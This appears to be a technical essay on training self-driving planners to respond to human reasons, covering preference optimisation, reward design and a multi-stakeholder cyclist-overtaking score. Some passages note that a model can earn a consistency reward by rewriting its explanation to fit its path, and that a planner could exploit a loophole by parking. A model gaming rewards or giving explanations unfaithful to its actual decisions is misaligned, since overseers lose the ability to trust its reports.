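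Li and colleagues count overtaking a cyclist as more aggressive than following one. One of their scenes has vulnerable road users and a parked vehicle ahead, with another vehicle approaching. The original planner tended to stay behind, while the tuned planner used the opposite lane to get past. The annotators judged driving style, so their answers do not show that passing was a good decision.

*Drive My Way* (2026) lets the passenger choose a driving style. Evaluators watched clips of the same scene driven under conservative, neutral and aggressive instructions, and judged that its driving matched the instructions better than that of two earlier systems. This tests only part of tracking, because the passenger's stated wish is only one of the reasons the car should respond to.

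### Rules as the judge

*DriveDPO* criticises Li and colleagues for concentrating on style without explicitly considering safety. It uses DPO, but a simulator makes the comparisons. The simulator scores each trajectory by the formula

score = no collision × on the road × (5·progress + 5·time to collision + 2·comfort)/12

where each term lies between 0 and 1, and only collisions that are the car's fault count. The planner first learns from a combination of this score and closeness to the human's trajectory. In the DPO stage, it samples 1,024 trajectories per scene. The winner is the one with the best combined score, and the loser is the one closest to the human's trajectory among those that score below 0.3. The planner thus learns to tell safe trajectories from dangerous ones that look almost human.

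On NAVSIM, a public test based on recorded scenes, the planner scored 82.5 out of 100 with imitation alone, 87.2 with rules alone and 88.8 with both. DPO raised this to 90.0, compared with 94.8 for human drivers. Pairing the best and worst trajectories from the simulator gave only 89.3, so more than half of the improvement comes from choosing rejected trajectories that are close to the human one. The test favours this method because it uses the same formula as the training. In a separate closed-loop test, the planner completed 30.6 per cent of its routes without violations, barely more than the 30.0 per cent of an older system.

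Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, use nearly the same rules but without pairs. They take the quarter of the trajectories closest to the human's and sort them into desirable, undesirable and intermediate groups. Training raises the probability of each desirable trajectory and lowers that of each undesirable one, using the intermediate group as the reference point. This lets more of the trajectories contribute to training. The reward sums the logarithms of the scores, which is equivalent to multiplying the scores, so fast progress cannot make up for a collision. This stage raised the NAVSIM score from 88.3 to 89.6.

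Neither method uses human ratings, and the "preferences" come from whoever wrote the scoring formula. The formula has no term for solid lines or for the distance at which a car passes a cyclist. If waiting behind the cyclist halves the progress score and all other scores are perfect, waiting scores 79 and passing across the double line scores 100. *DriveDPO* acknowledges that a fixed formula cannot capture every risk. Chen and colleagues add that their method needs a compatible simulator and that the other vehicles in their test do not react to the car.

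### A vision-language model as the judge

A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, can evaluate trajectories without a fixed formula. In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro camera images, the car's speed and route, and overhead drawings of 12 trajectories from a planner. They prompted Gemini to describe the scene, the important objects and the risks before picking one trajectory. They then paired the chosen trajectory with each of the other 11, which gave 11 comparisons per scene for DPO.

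They tested the planner against Waymo's human ratings. The second column gives the average distance from the trajectory that raters liked best.

| Training | Rater feedback score | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 7.29 | 3.11 |
| Gemini's comparisons only | 7.44 | 3.79 |
| Imitation of the top-rated trajectory | 7.84 | 3.08 |
| Imitation and human comparisons | 8.01 | 2.67 |
| Imitation and Gemini's comparisons | 8.16 | 2.88 |

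The full method raised the score by 11.94 per cent, but nearly two-thirds of that gain came from imitating the trajectories that human raters had scored highest. Gemini's comparisons alone improved the score only slightly and moved the planner further from the raters' favourite trajectory.

Training on Gemini's comparisons gave the planner a higher score than training on human ones, which Xu, Jerfel and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of Gemini's comparisons. But human raters had scored only three trajectories per scene, while Gemini supplied 11 pairs, so the experiment does not show which judge was better. The human comparisons brought the planner closer to the raters' favourite trajectory.

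Gemini's choices also scored little better than the planner's own. The trajectories it picked averaged 7.30, compared with 7.23 for those the planner considered most likely. Choosing the trajectory in the middle of the 12 gave 7.29. This is partly because the score's wide tolerances hide small improvements, as Xu, Jerfel and colleagues point out. Measured by distance, Gemini's picks were clearly better than the most likely ones, at 2.95 metres against 3.19.

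### From ratings to reasons

A rating does not include the reason for it, so a planner can learn the wrong reason. If the lawful trajectory was also the smoother one in every comparison, a planner that had learned only to drive smoothly would match all the ratings. But it would drive past a stopped school bus if stopping in time required hard braking.

Engineers can reduce this problem by choosing scenes in which the lawful option is the rough one, just as recordings from roads with dashed lines helped to separate the law from other reasons for waiting. They can also ask raters for their reasons. Waymo's raters already judge five criteria, but the rater feedback score uses only the total, so an 8 may mean that a trajectory was illegal or that it was slow and overcautious. A planner could learn to predict each deduction separately, as Chen and colleagues' planner does for each of the simulator's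 rules. This would show which criterion lowered a trajectory's score, but only for the five criteria that raters judge.

Raters also judge driving from a screen, so they do not feel how close the car is, as people on the road do. In one scene from *VL-DPO*, a jaywalking pedestrian has nearly finished crossing. The original planner is cautious, while the tuned one drives on more efficiently. The paper presents this as better understanding of the situation, but the pedestrian might have preferred the caution.

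But raters have advantages over the people involved. They are not in a hurry to get somewhere, and Waymo's raters can see what the other road users did next. They can give a low rating to an overtake that looked safe to the driver but was not, so their ratings can come closer to Veluwenkamp's normative reasons than the driver's choice does. Engineers could recruit cyclists as raters to learn how a close pass feels.

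Another safeguard is to limit what one person's preferences can change. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) learns how much weight a passenger gives to several aspects of the drive but keeps the weight on collision risk fixed, so the passenger cannot lower that weight to trade safety for speed. But the risk term is based on time to collision, so it may miss a close pass.

When a model replaces the raters as judge, whether the planner responds to human reasons depends on that model. Tests of such judges can have the same problem if they also rely on a model's labels. *DriveJudge* (2026) evaluates its judge on 862 pairs of trajectories that GPT-4 labelled and humans checked. The researchers removed pairs without a clear preference. Kozlovski argues that people's reasons sometimes do not favour a single option. Some of the removed pairs may be such cases, where a judge's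 choice would be hardest to justify.

Human ratings are best kept for the final test. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues did this, and adding Gemini's comparisons to imitation raised the score from human raters from 7.84 to 8.16, regardless of how Gemini made its choices. Engineers need far fewer ratings to test a planner than to train one, so they can ask more people and use tighter tolerances around cyclists. Gemini also listed the hazards it had detected before each choice, which helps engineers find mistakes. However, only the choice entered the loss, and the explanation may not match what determined it.

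## Training perception, prediction and planning under one reward

The methods described so far mostly train one component at a time. The 2023 proposal called for human reasons to pass through the whole chain from sensing to steering, and described fully self-driving cars as still quite far off. Developers now train most or all of the chain together, and some of the resulting cars already carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat.

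### End-to-end driving in late 2026

An end-to-end system turns sensor data into a trajectory, and its developers can train it as a whole. Wayve, a British company, uses a single network for the entire driving task, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Mercedes-Benz agreed in September 2026 to put Wayve's system in production cars within two years (Lambert, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars within 2 years*).

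Tesla also replaced its modular code with an end-to-end design. Understanding AI reports that Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the old code was much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult". Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, went into service in Austin in September 2026, according to TMTPost's *让人类交出方向盘* (2026).

Waymo trains the parts of its driving model together but keeps some of what passes between them readable. *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) explains that training can use errors in the output to correct the whole model. The parts exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers with no fixed human meaning, but the model also produces explicit objects and road elements. One part is a vision-language model, which supplies hints to a faster system because Waymo (2026) considers such models too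 slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space.

NVIDIA, which sells chips and software to carmakers, runs a conventional system alongside a reasoning model from its Alpamayo series. Each proposes a trajectory, and an arbitration layer chooses between them, according to Nikkei Business's *E2E Autonomous Driving Summit Seminar Review* (2026). The latest model in the series, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters, which NVIDIA reduces to about 2 billion for use in a car.

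Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, argues that relying on a single end-to-end system is risky because even the best AI models still hallucinate, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo competes with companies that rely on such systems, so he has an interest in making this argument. Waymo's own slides report 82 to 92 per cent fewer crashes than average human drivers in three categories, over more than 170 million driverless miles. That is good evidence for the safety of Waymo's service as a whole, but it does not show how much the readable parts of its system contribute.

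### Four scores for one answer

*AutoDrive-P³* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a shared reward to train a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. On nuScenes, the model receives three seconds of front-camera video and the car's speed and recent path. It writes one answer in three parts: boxes around the key objects, a prediction of what each object will do (stop, go straight, turn left or turn right), and six points the car should reach over the next three seconds. In its detailed mode, it also writes its reasoning before each part.

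Key objects are those a human driver would watch to prevent danger. The researchers removed distant objects and checked the rest by hand, which left an average of about one key object per nuScenes frame. This filtering excludes a distant parked car before training, so nobody has to choose a weight for it in a detection loss.

The model first learns to imitate prepared answers. It then writes eight answers for each scene, and a program scores them:

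R = format + 2·perception + 2·prediction + 5·planning

The format term rewards the correct layout. Perception is the average overlap between the model's boxes and the correct ones, multiplied by the average of precision and recall. Prediction is the share of matched boxes with the right action, multiplied by the perception score, so a correct forecast for a badly placed cyclist earns little. The planning score is

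planning = 2/(1 + eᵈ)

where d is the average distance in metres from the path the human drove, up to a cap. The score is 1 for a perfect match, 0.54 at 1 metre and 0.24 at 2 metres.

Suppose a cyclist is the only key object. One answer draws a box around the cyclist with an overlap of 0.8, correctly predicts the cyclist's action and plans a path 0.5 metres from the human driver's. It scores 1 + 1.6 + 1.6 + 3.8 = 8.0. Another answer plans the same path but never mentions the cyclist, and scores 4.8. A reward for planning alone would give both answers the same score, even though the second avoided the cyclist by luck.

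Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Because each answer has only one total score, a bad path also lowers the credit for correct boxes in the same answer. This effect averages out over many answers, but the total score is still an imprecise signal for training a detector.

On nuScenes, the planning score measures only closeness to the human driver's path. For NAVSIM, Ye and colleagues add the rule-based score that *DriveDPO* also uses. This score covers collisions, progress and comfort, but not solid lines or the gap to a cyclist.

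One of Ye and colleagues' own examples shows the weakness of rewarding imitation. Two trucks are parked by the roadside, and the human driver seems to pass one of them too closely. The model plans a path further from the truck, which Ye and colleagues consider safer, but their reward penalises it for differing from the human's. A path that is 0.7 metres from the human's on average loses 1.7 of the 5 planning points.

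### What the perception and prediction rewards added

Ye and colleagues compared three stages of training on nuScenes. The last column is the average share of planned paths that would hit something.

| Training | Perception score | Prediction score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.17% |
| Imitation, then planning reward | Not reported | Not reported | 0.12% |
| Imitation, then all rewards | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.06% |

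Adding the perception and prediction rewards halved the collision rate from 0.12 to 0.06 per cent, a difference of three or four frames in a test set of about 6,000. The researchers always removed these two rewards together, so the experiment does not show which of them mattered. The table's two missing scores would have been the most informative, because they would show whether a planning reward by itself improves the detector.

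The researchers also tried giving planning a weight of 7 and the other terms a weight of 1 each. The average distance from the human's path rose from 0.33 to 0.34 metres. They take this as a sign that too much weight on planning makes planning worse, but a difference of one centimetre is weak evidence for that.

The written reasoning made only a small difference. Without it, the model scored 90.2 on NAVSIM instead of 90.6, and its collision rate on nuScenes was 0.08 per cent instead of 0.06. Even without the reasoning, the model produced only about one plan per second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that time.

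The prompt also makes it hard to tell whether the model responds to reasons. It states the car's own "future action", and the commands in the data set are left, right, straight and stop. A fifth of the nuScenes frames are labelled "stop". In those frames the prompt apparently tells the model to stop, so the results give little evidence of whether it would have found the reason for stopping in the video.

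### Rewarding agreement between reasoning and action

The rewards in *AutoDrive-P³* do not measure whether the written reasoning is consistent with the planned path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), an earlier model in the Alpamayo series, has a reward for this consistency. The model writes a short explanation, such as that it is slowing for a stop sign and crossing traffic, and then plans a path for about the next six seconds.

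To calculate the consistency reward, a program translates the planned path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left". It then extracts the intended manoeuvre from the explanation and compares the two. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 otherwise, including when the program cannot interpret the explanation.

There are two other rewards. A large reasoning model grades the explanation from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference explanation, and a trajectory reward penalises collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human's path. NVIDIA added the rewards one after another to a small version of the model:

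| Training | Reasoning grade | Agreement with action | Distance from human path (m) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 | 6.9% |
| + reasoning reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 | 5.8% |
| + consistency reward | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 | 6.2% |
| + safety reward | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 | 3.7% |

With the reasoning reward alone, the explanations improved but matched the car's actions less often. A designer who looked only at the explanations would have thought the car was getting better at responding to reasons. The consistency reward corrected the mismatch and brought the car's paths closer to the human driver's. It did not reduce close encounters, which fell substantially only when NVIDIA added a reward for safety.

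The consistency reward compares manoeuvres and ignores the reasons given for them. If the text mentions slowing down for a cyclist and the car slows down, the reward is 1, even if the network was reacting to a red light further on. The model can also earn the reward by changing the explanation to suit the path. An engineer can therefore use the text to tell what the car is about to do, but not why.

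The reference explanations have a similar gap, because nobody asked the drivers for their reasons. Models such as GPT-5 wrote many of the explanations from the two seconds before a decision, the six seconds after it and the path the human drove. The reasoning reward is therefore higher for explanations that resemble another model's guess.

Training the model to write explanations may still improve its driving. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, *Alpamayo-R1* left the road in 11 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for a version that only planned paths. Close encounters fell from 4 to 3 per cent, but the margins of error are too wide to count this as an improvement. The model is fast enough for a car, taking 99 milliseconds per plan, 70 of them to write the explanation.

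### How a bad path corrects the detector

When engineers train a whole network on its final path, the chain rule of calculus determines how strongly an error in the path corrects the detector:

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂z · ∂z/∂w

Here w is one of the detector's internal numbers, z is the position it outputs for an object, y is the planned path and L is the loss on that path. The middle factor measures how much the path depends on the object's detected position.

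Suppose the loss is the square of the path's error, and the path is 0.5 metres too close to a cyclist. The first factor is 1. If the planner shifts its path by 0.9 metres for every metre the cyclist's reported position moves, the product of the first two factors is 0.9. For a parked car on the far side of a canal, the path might shift by only 0.01 metres per metre, so the product would be 0.01. The correction for the cyclist is therefore 90 times as strong, without a designer having to set that weight by hand.

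This is an advantage over training each component separately. In Tempe, if a learned component had controlled whether the system kept the pedestrian's tracking history, and engineers had trained that component on the quality of the final path, training would have favoured keeping the history, because good paths depend on it.

But under the same formula, a reason can disappear from the whole chain. If the planner has learned to ignore cyclists, the middle factor is zero, and even a dangerously close pass gives the detector no training signal about them. A perception reward like the one in *AutoDrive-P³* still corrects the detector.

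Developers can also block the correction deliberately. In *Alpamayo-R1*, the component that generates the final path takes the language model's internal state as input, but training does not use that component's errors to update the language model. The language model instead learns about paths by predicting them in a coarser form. "End-to-end" training therefore does not guarantee that every mistake in the final path is used to correct the part that caused it.

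### Fewer places to inspect or add a reason

Training perception, prediction and planning together can help human reasons influence all three, but it can also make it harder to add the built-in check on human reasons that the 2023 proposal called for.

The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash in detail because Uber's software produced a classification and a predicted path at each step. If a network outputs only a trajectory, investigators have the sensor data and the path but no readable record of the steps between them. The boxes in *AutoDrive-P³* and the object list in Waymo's model provide some of that record. But the later stages of both models also receive information that is not in these outputs. A cyclist can be listed correctly without affecting the path, so a correct list does not prove that the planner used it.

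Adding a reason also becomes harder. Waymo could change its cars' priorities around stopped school buses with an update. Engineers with a single network could change the training data or the reward and retrain the network, but that could alter its behaviour in other situations. They could instead put the rule after the network, for example in an arbitration layer like NVIDIA's. But if both of the systems it arbitrates between propose passing the bus, the layer needs its own safe fallback, such as staying stopped.

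Elluswamy has a fair point that human values are hard to write down, and the faults that Knox and colleagues found in hand-written rewards support it. But even in an end-to-end design, someone has to choose the score or the recorded driving that the network learns from. A poor choice also does more damage there, because it shapes perception as well as planning. When engineers train a detector separately, it learns to locate cyclists accurately whether or not the planner's reward uses that accuracy. If they later add a term for the cyclist's feeling of safety, they may need to retrain only the planner. Training a whole network to avoid collisions doesn't reward it for distinguishing a gap of 0.5 metres from one of 1.5 metres, since neither is a collision. The network may therefore lose the measurement that the new term requires. Preventing that loss is a better reason for a separate perception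 reward than the three or four collisions it avoided on nuScenes.

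## Scoring a manoeuvre by the reasons of the driver, the cyclist and the lawmaker

A reward term for the cyclist's feeling of safety leaves out the driver, who wants to get past, and the lawmaker, who does not want cars to cross the double line. Designers who add up such reasons have to decide whose count and how much. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) makes that decision explicit by giving each person a separate function and weight. Calvert, the first author of the 2023 proposal, also co-wrote this paper.

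### Three people and four trajectories

They adapted their scenario from a video in which a Tesla stayed behind a cyclist on a no-passing road while a human driver ahead overtook illegally. In their simulation, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h, about walking pace. The road has two lanes, each 3.5 metres wide, a speed limit of 30 km/h and no oncoming traffic. The score for a trajectory is

S = B · Σᵢ wᵢ · Σⱼ αᵢⱼ·Fᵢⱼ

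Here Fᵢⱼ measures how well the trajectory satisfies reason j of person i, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all time steps. The weight αᵢⱼ is the importance of that reason to the person, and wᵢ is the importance of the person to the designers. B is a balance term that lowers the score when the weights wᵢ are unequal. Each person in the simulation has only one reason, so every α is 1. At each time step, the three functions are:

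lawmaker = e^(−0.2·x)

driver = e^(−0.2·t)

cyclist = e^(−0.2·y) · e^(−0.2·u)

The car is x metres over the line, apparently the one between the lanes. It has followed the cyclist for t seconds longer than the driver's patience. It is y metres closer to the cyclist than the cyclist wants, and has stayed that close for u seconds longer than the cyclist tolerates. Each quantity is zero until the car exceeds the person's limit, so a person with no objection gives a score of 1. Suryana and colleagues cite studies showing that drivers grow impatient when they wait and that cyclists ride differently when a car follows them for long. These studies support a score that falls as each quantity grows, but they do not provide the value 0.2.

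The simulated car follows the cyclist until the score drops below 0.7. The program then compares four trajectories. In three, the car overtakes the cyclist with a small, medium or large gap, and in the fourth it stays behind. The large-gap trajectory takes the car furthest into the oncoming lane.

### Why the closest pass wins

With equal weights, the small-gap trajectory got the highest score and staying behind got the lowest. Suryana and colleagues take this as a sign that overtaking with minimal clearance satisfies the tracking condition better here than waiting does. They add that a high score is not an endorsement of breaking the law and that the scoring is meant to reveal such conflicts.

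The result depends heavily on how gradually the cyclist's score falls as the car gets closer. A car that is one metre too close still scores e^(−0.2), or 0.82, for distance. If the cyclist wants 1.5 metres, a car that touches them scores 0.74. By contrast, following for ten seconds too long reduces the driver's score to 0.14, although at these speeds spending ten seconds behind the cyclist delays the driver by only about 8 seconds. Following closely also lowers the cyclist's score, so two of the three people's scores fall while the car waits.

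An example with invented distances shows how this adds up over ten seconds. The small-gap trajectory is 1 metre too close to the cyclist and 0.5 metres over the line for 3 seconds. The large-gap trajectory gives the cyclist as much room as they want but is 1.5 metres over the line for 4 seconds. The car that stays behind is slightly closer than the cyclist prefers, and both the cyclist's tolerance and the driver's patience have run out by the start of the ten seconds.

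| Trajectory | Lawmaker | Driver | Cyclist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.972 |
| Large gap | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.965 |
| Stay behind | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.622 |

Averaging over time makes the close pass look even milder. The cyclist's score is 0.82 while the car is alongside, but 0.95 over the ten seconds. Over a full minute it would be 0.99, although the pass would be just as frightening.

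The functions also tend to score compromises lower than extremes. Suppose the car needs 2 more metres than its lane offers. If it takes both from the cyclist, the cyclist's score is 0.67 and the lawmaker's is 1, for a total of 1.67. If it takes one metre from each, both scores are 0.82 and the total is 1.64. The first metre taken from either one lowers that score more than the second does. So if the manoeuvres take equally long, one of the two extremes, taking all the space from the cyclist or all of it from the lawmaker, is at least as good as any compromise, whatever the weights.

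This may explain the results Suryana and colleagues got when they varied the weights. The small gap scored best when the driver's weight was high, the large gap when the cyclist's was, and staying behind when the lawmaker's was. They describe no weights for which the medium gap alone scored best. Small changes in the weights could also abruptly change which option scored best. A penalty that grows with the square of the distance would favour compromise, because the penalty for 2 metres would be four times the penalty for 1 metre.

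A hard minimum distance would rule out any trajectory that comes closer than the cyclist's limit at any moment. In the example, this rules out passing with the small gap, so passing with the large gap scores best. But the car still crosses the double line, because staying behind scores worst of the remaining options. To keep the car in its lane, designers would need a hard limit for the lawmaker too. The car also needs a fallback for when no trajectory satisfies every limit.

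The minimum gap has to be set in metres rather than as a score. On the published curve, the distance score falls to 0.7 only when the car is 1.8 metres too close, so a minimum score of 0.7 would not rule out hitting a cyclist who wants 1.5 metres of space. The car would also need a margin for errors in its estimate of the gap.

### The balance term

Suryana and colleagues added the balance term because meaningful human control fails if the system leaves out a relevant person's reasons altogether. For n people and an ideal weight w* = 1/n, it is

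B = [1 − √(Σ(wᵢ − w*)²/n) / √(Σw*²)] · min(wᵢ/w*)

B is 1 when all the weights are equal and 0 when anyone's weight is 0. For weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the typical deviation from the ideal weight is 0.189 and the denominator is 0.577, so the bracket is 0.673. Multiplying this by 0.6, the ratio of the smallest weight to the ideal one, gives a B of 0.404. The paper gives 0.487, which is the result if the denominator is 1. Suryana repeats both the formula and the 0.487 in a 2026 dissertation.

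The discrepancy does not affect which trajectory scores highest, because B depends only on the weights and so multiplies all four trajectories' scores by the same number. Suryana and colleagues suggest that designers who want strict obedience to traffic law may sometimes have to adjust the balance term as well as the weights. Once the weights are fixed, adjusting it cannot help, because the order of the trajectories stays the same. If B is 0, however, all the scores are 0 and the program has no basis for choosing.

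B also does not detect a trajectory that neglects someone. With equal weights, B is 1 even if the car drives straight at the cyclist. A better check would use the people's scores for each trajectory, for instance by multiplying the average of the three scores by the lowest. In the example, this gives 0.92 for the small gap, 0.87 for the large gap and 0.27 for staying behind. The small gap still scores highest, so the designers would also have to make the cyclist's function steeper.

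### From judging trajectories to training a planner

The score ranks trajectories that a planner has already produced, and Suryana uses the ranking only for evaluation and comparison. In the same dissertation, Suryana argues that a car has to track human reasons in all its components, from perception to control, which is an argument for using those reasons in training as well.

Reinforcement learning could use the three functions as a reward at every time step, but the planner would soon learn to park in its lane and let the cyclist ride away. The driver's function counts only time spent close behind the cyclist and ignores progress, so a parked car soon earns a perfect score on all three functions. This is not a problem while the program chooses among four sensible trajectories. In training, designers would have to add a term for progress and a much larger penalty for collisions.

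The planner's input would also need to include how long the car has been following the cyclist, because the same position behind the cyclist can score 1 or 0.14 for the driver, depending on what happened earlier. The simulated cyclist rides straight ahead at a constant speed, so a planner trained only with such cyclists would not learn what to do when one swerves or speeds up under pressure.

Designers would have to choose the weights before training and retrain the planner to change them, unless they gave it the weights as an input and trained it on many combinations. With fixed weights, the balance term would contribute nothing to training, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the best way of driving.

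Direct preference optimisation, using the score to compare the planner's own proposals, would be more cautious. Comparing those proposals is less likely to lead the planner to exploit loopholes, such as parking to get a high score. But with the published functions and equal weights, it would still train the car to pass cyclists too closely.

### What experts and drivers said

The reasons in the score are the designers' assumptions about three people, and interviews could replace some of those assumptions with evidence. For the study with the cyclist video, Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 of the 35 experts they contacted. Twelve worked in universities and six in industry, in the Netherlands, the United States, Britain and Israel. The experts first described what an automated car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and the researchers sorted their answers into 13 kinds of reason.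 The score covers some of these in some form, including safety, traffic law and efficiency, but leaves out others, such as fairness, emissions and local customs. The last four interviews added no new kinds, according to the published version.

After the video, the experts predicted what would happen next, and some also said what the car should do. Only one, a specialist in the law on automated vehicles, said it should stay behind the cyclist. Several said it should overtake despite the double line. Five expected the human driver to take over and pass.

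The experts also used safety to support opposite actions. One favoured staying behind to avoid a risky manoeuvre, and another favoured overtaking to stop holding up traffic. Some pointed out that a car following closely can make a cyclist uncomfortable, which supports that part of the cyclist's function. Another said that in the UK a driver may overtake a cyclist riding below 10 mph. If so, the lawmaker there would not object to passing the simulated cyclist, who rides at about 3 mph.

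Suryana and colleagues derived an order of priority from these answers that puts the safety of cyclists and other vulnerable road users first. The score with equal weights contradicts this order when it selects the smallest gap. The order also has limits. Suryana and colleagues describe it as a Western view, and the experts spoke as professionals, not as cyclists who had just been passed by a car.

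Other questions in the questionnaire could help set the weights and functions. Suryana and colleagues asked the experts to rank the passenger, the cyclist and the policymaker by importance. The experts also imagined being each of these people and rated, from 0 to 100, how much the car considered that person's intention at seven moments of an overtake. The researchers left the analysis of these answers for later work.

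Suppose the average rating from the cyclist's position was 30 when the car was one metre too close. The distance score at that moment should then be 0.3, which requires a steepness of 1.2 instead of 0.2. That change would lower the small gap's average in the example from 0.972 to 0.920, so the large gap would score higher. A few ratings could therefore reverse the result without any change in the weights.

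*User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) uses existing interviews with 103 people in Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta programme, 99 of which were suitable for analysis. The researchers searched the transcripts for passages where drivers mentioned accelerating, braking, or keeping or changing lanes near words about safety or trust. They then judged whether the car had done what the driver had reason to expect.

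| What the driver expressed | Car tracked the driver's reasons | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusted the car | 22 | 2 |
| Did not trust the car | 1 | 9 |

All 37 passages about feeling unsafe involved a car that had not tracked the driver's reasons, but so did 13 of the 54 about feeling safe. Some of these drivers felt safe because they could quickly take over, and others assumed the car knew better. Feeling safe is therefore a poor proxy for tracking, especially in a driverless car, where the passenger cannot take over. The same researchers judged both the feeling and the tracking from the same passages, which may have made the link between them look stronger than it is.

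The interviews also suggest that the driver's function is too narrow. Drivers complained when the car failed to match the speed of traffic while merging, and when it changed lanes in ways a human would not. Designers could add matching traffic speed and human-like lane changes as further reasons, each with its own α weight. But the programme's users had chosen to try unfinished software, and Suryana and colleagues studied only drivers, so a cyclist's function needs evidence from cyclists.

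### Whose reason is it?

The score assigns one reason to each person, as if the cyclist's safety concerned only the cyclist. Veluwenkamp's objection to the theory of meaningful human control challenges this. The first half of the objection is that a car should track normative reasons, not beliefs or desires. This counts against the driver's function, which measures impatience. A driver who doesn't know their meeting has been cancelled is just as impatient but has less reason to hurry.

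The theory is also supposed to identify who is responsible when an automated system causes harm. Some of its supporters think tracking helps with this, because the people whose reasons the car tracks have the kind of control that makes them responsible. That works only if a reason belongs to a particular person. Your promise to collect your daughter may be a reason for you alone, but classical utilitarianism and many related moral theories treat all moral reasons as shared. On these theories, the danger to the cyclist is equally a reason for the driver, the lawmaker and the car's designers, so the car's response to it is no basis for singling out any of them as responsible.

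Veluwenkamp describes three possible responses. Supporters can deny that all reasons are shared, but this would conflict with a large part of moral philosophy. They can track beliefs and desires instead, which always belong to somebody, but then they lose the support of the theories of responsibility behind their account. Or they can stop using tracking to assign responsibility. Tracking would then require only that the car respond to the relevant reasons and facts, and tracing would determine who is responsible. Veluwenkamp considers this third option the most plausible. It is also the easiest to apply to a training objective, because a reward can include a reason without specifying whose it is.

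Suryana and colleagues accepted the first half of the objection when they adopted Veluwenkamp's definition for the expert study. Their results also link many reasons to several people each. For example, obeying traffic rules involves lawmakers, other road users and designers. This fits the third option well, since one cannot tell who is responsible from a reason that several people share.

Treating safety as a shared reason would also change the score. Suryana and colleagues describe the driver as wanting to avoid delay "while still maintaining safety", but the driver's function includes only the delay. Their questionnaire for the experts also says the policymaker wants everyone to keep to their lanes for safety. If the three people are still weighted equally, but the driver and the lawmaker each give half their weight to the cyclist's function, that function has two-thirds of the total weight.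 In the example, the large gap then scores 0.983 and the small gap 0.959, so the car gives the cyclist more room.

Under Veluwenkamp's third option, investigators of a frighteningly close pass would look for someone who understood that the car could score 0.82 for distance while passing a metre too close, and who accepted responsibility for letting it drive that way. The driver would not be responsible merely because the car had responded to their impatience.

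## Testing whether a driving model responds to the reasons it is given

A planner can choose the same manoeuvre as a human driver in every recorded scene and still fail the tracking condition. To test whether it responds to reasons, engineers have to change the reasons and see what the planner does.

### Two controllers that agree until daylight

Suppose engineers record 1,000 evening drives in which a car catches up with a cyclist. In 600 of them, a vehicle is coming the other way and the driver waits. In the other 400, the opposite lane is empty and the driver passes. From these recordings, controller A learns to wait when a vehicle is approaching, and controller B learns to wait when it detects headlights. Every approaching vehicle has its headlights on, so both controllers match the human drivers in all 1,000 drives and would also match them in the next 1,000 evening drives.

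The engineers then test both controllers in daylight. With the opposite lane empty, both pass. When a van approaches with its lights off, A waits and B pulls out in front of it. The van is a reason to wait, but it lacks the headlights that usually signal one. When a parked car has its headlights on, A passes and B waits unnecessarily.

Song, Huai and colleagues found something close to controller B in *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025). They trained vision-language models on about 50,000 samples of recorded driving. The full version received camera images, along with the car's speed, recent path and navigation goal as text, and wrote out its reasoning before it planned. Another version received only the text and wrote no reasoning. In closed-loop tests the text-only version scored 92.5 and the full version 92.4. A version with images and reasoning but without the text scored 79.2. Drivers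 who are about to stop have usually begun to brake, so the car's recent motion predicts the next three seconds well, whatever the reason for braking.

### CARE-Drive: settling the prompt

*CARE-Drive*, a test that Calvert and colleagues developed at Delft University of Technology, directly changes the reasons a model is given. The researchers gave vision-language models a simulated view from the driver's seat and a text listing speeds, distances and traffic. The car is behind a cyclist riding at 13 km/h on a road with double solid lines, and the model has to decide whether to overtake.

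They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller mini and nano versions, and left out newer models because of cost and limited access. The prompt presented the 13 kinds of human reasons from the expert interviews as a policy. Avoiding physical harm always came first, and the model had to weigh the others, such as legality, efficiency and comfort, by stated principles. The reference decision, taken from the same interviews, was to overtake.

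The researchers used the first stage to choose a prompt. In the test scenario, the car had followed the cyclist for 24 seconds, the opposite lane was empty, and nobody was behind the car. The prompts asked for a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning, or a comparison of the two options as separate branches. The table shows how often each model chose to overtake in 30 runs.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
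|---|---|---|---|
| No human reasons, any format | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human reasons, direct answer | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Human reasons, step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Human reasons, comparing branches | 30 | 25 | 11 |

Only the prompt changed, so the added text must have caused the models to overtake. But the researchers always supplied all 13 reasons together, so it is impossible to tell which ones mattered. They also didn't test an equally long but irrelevant text as a control.

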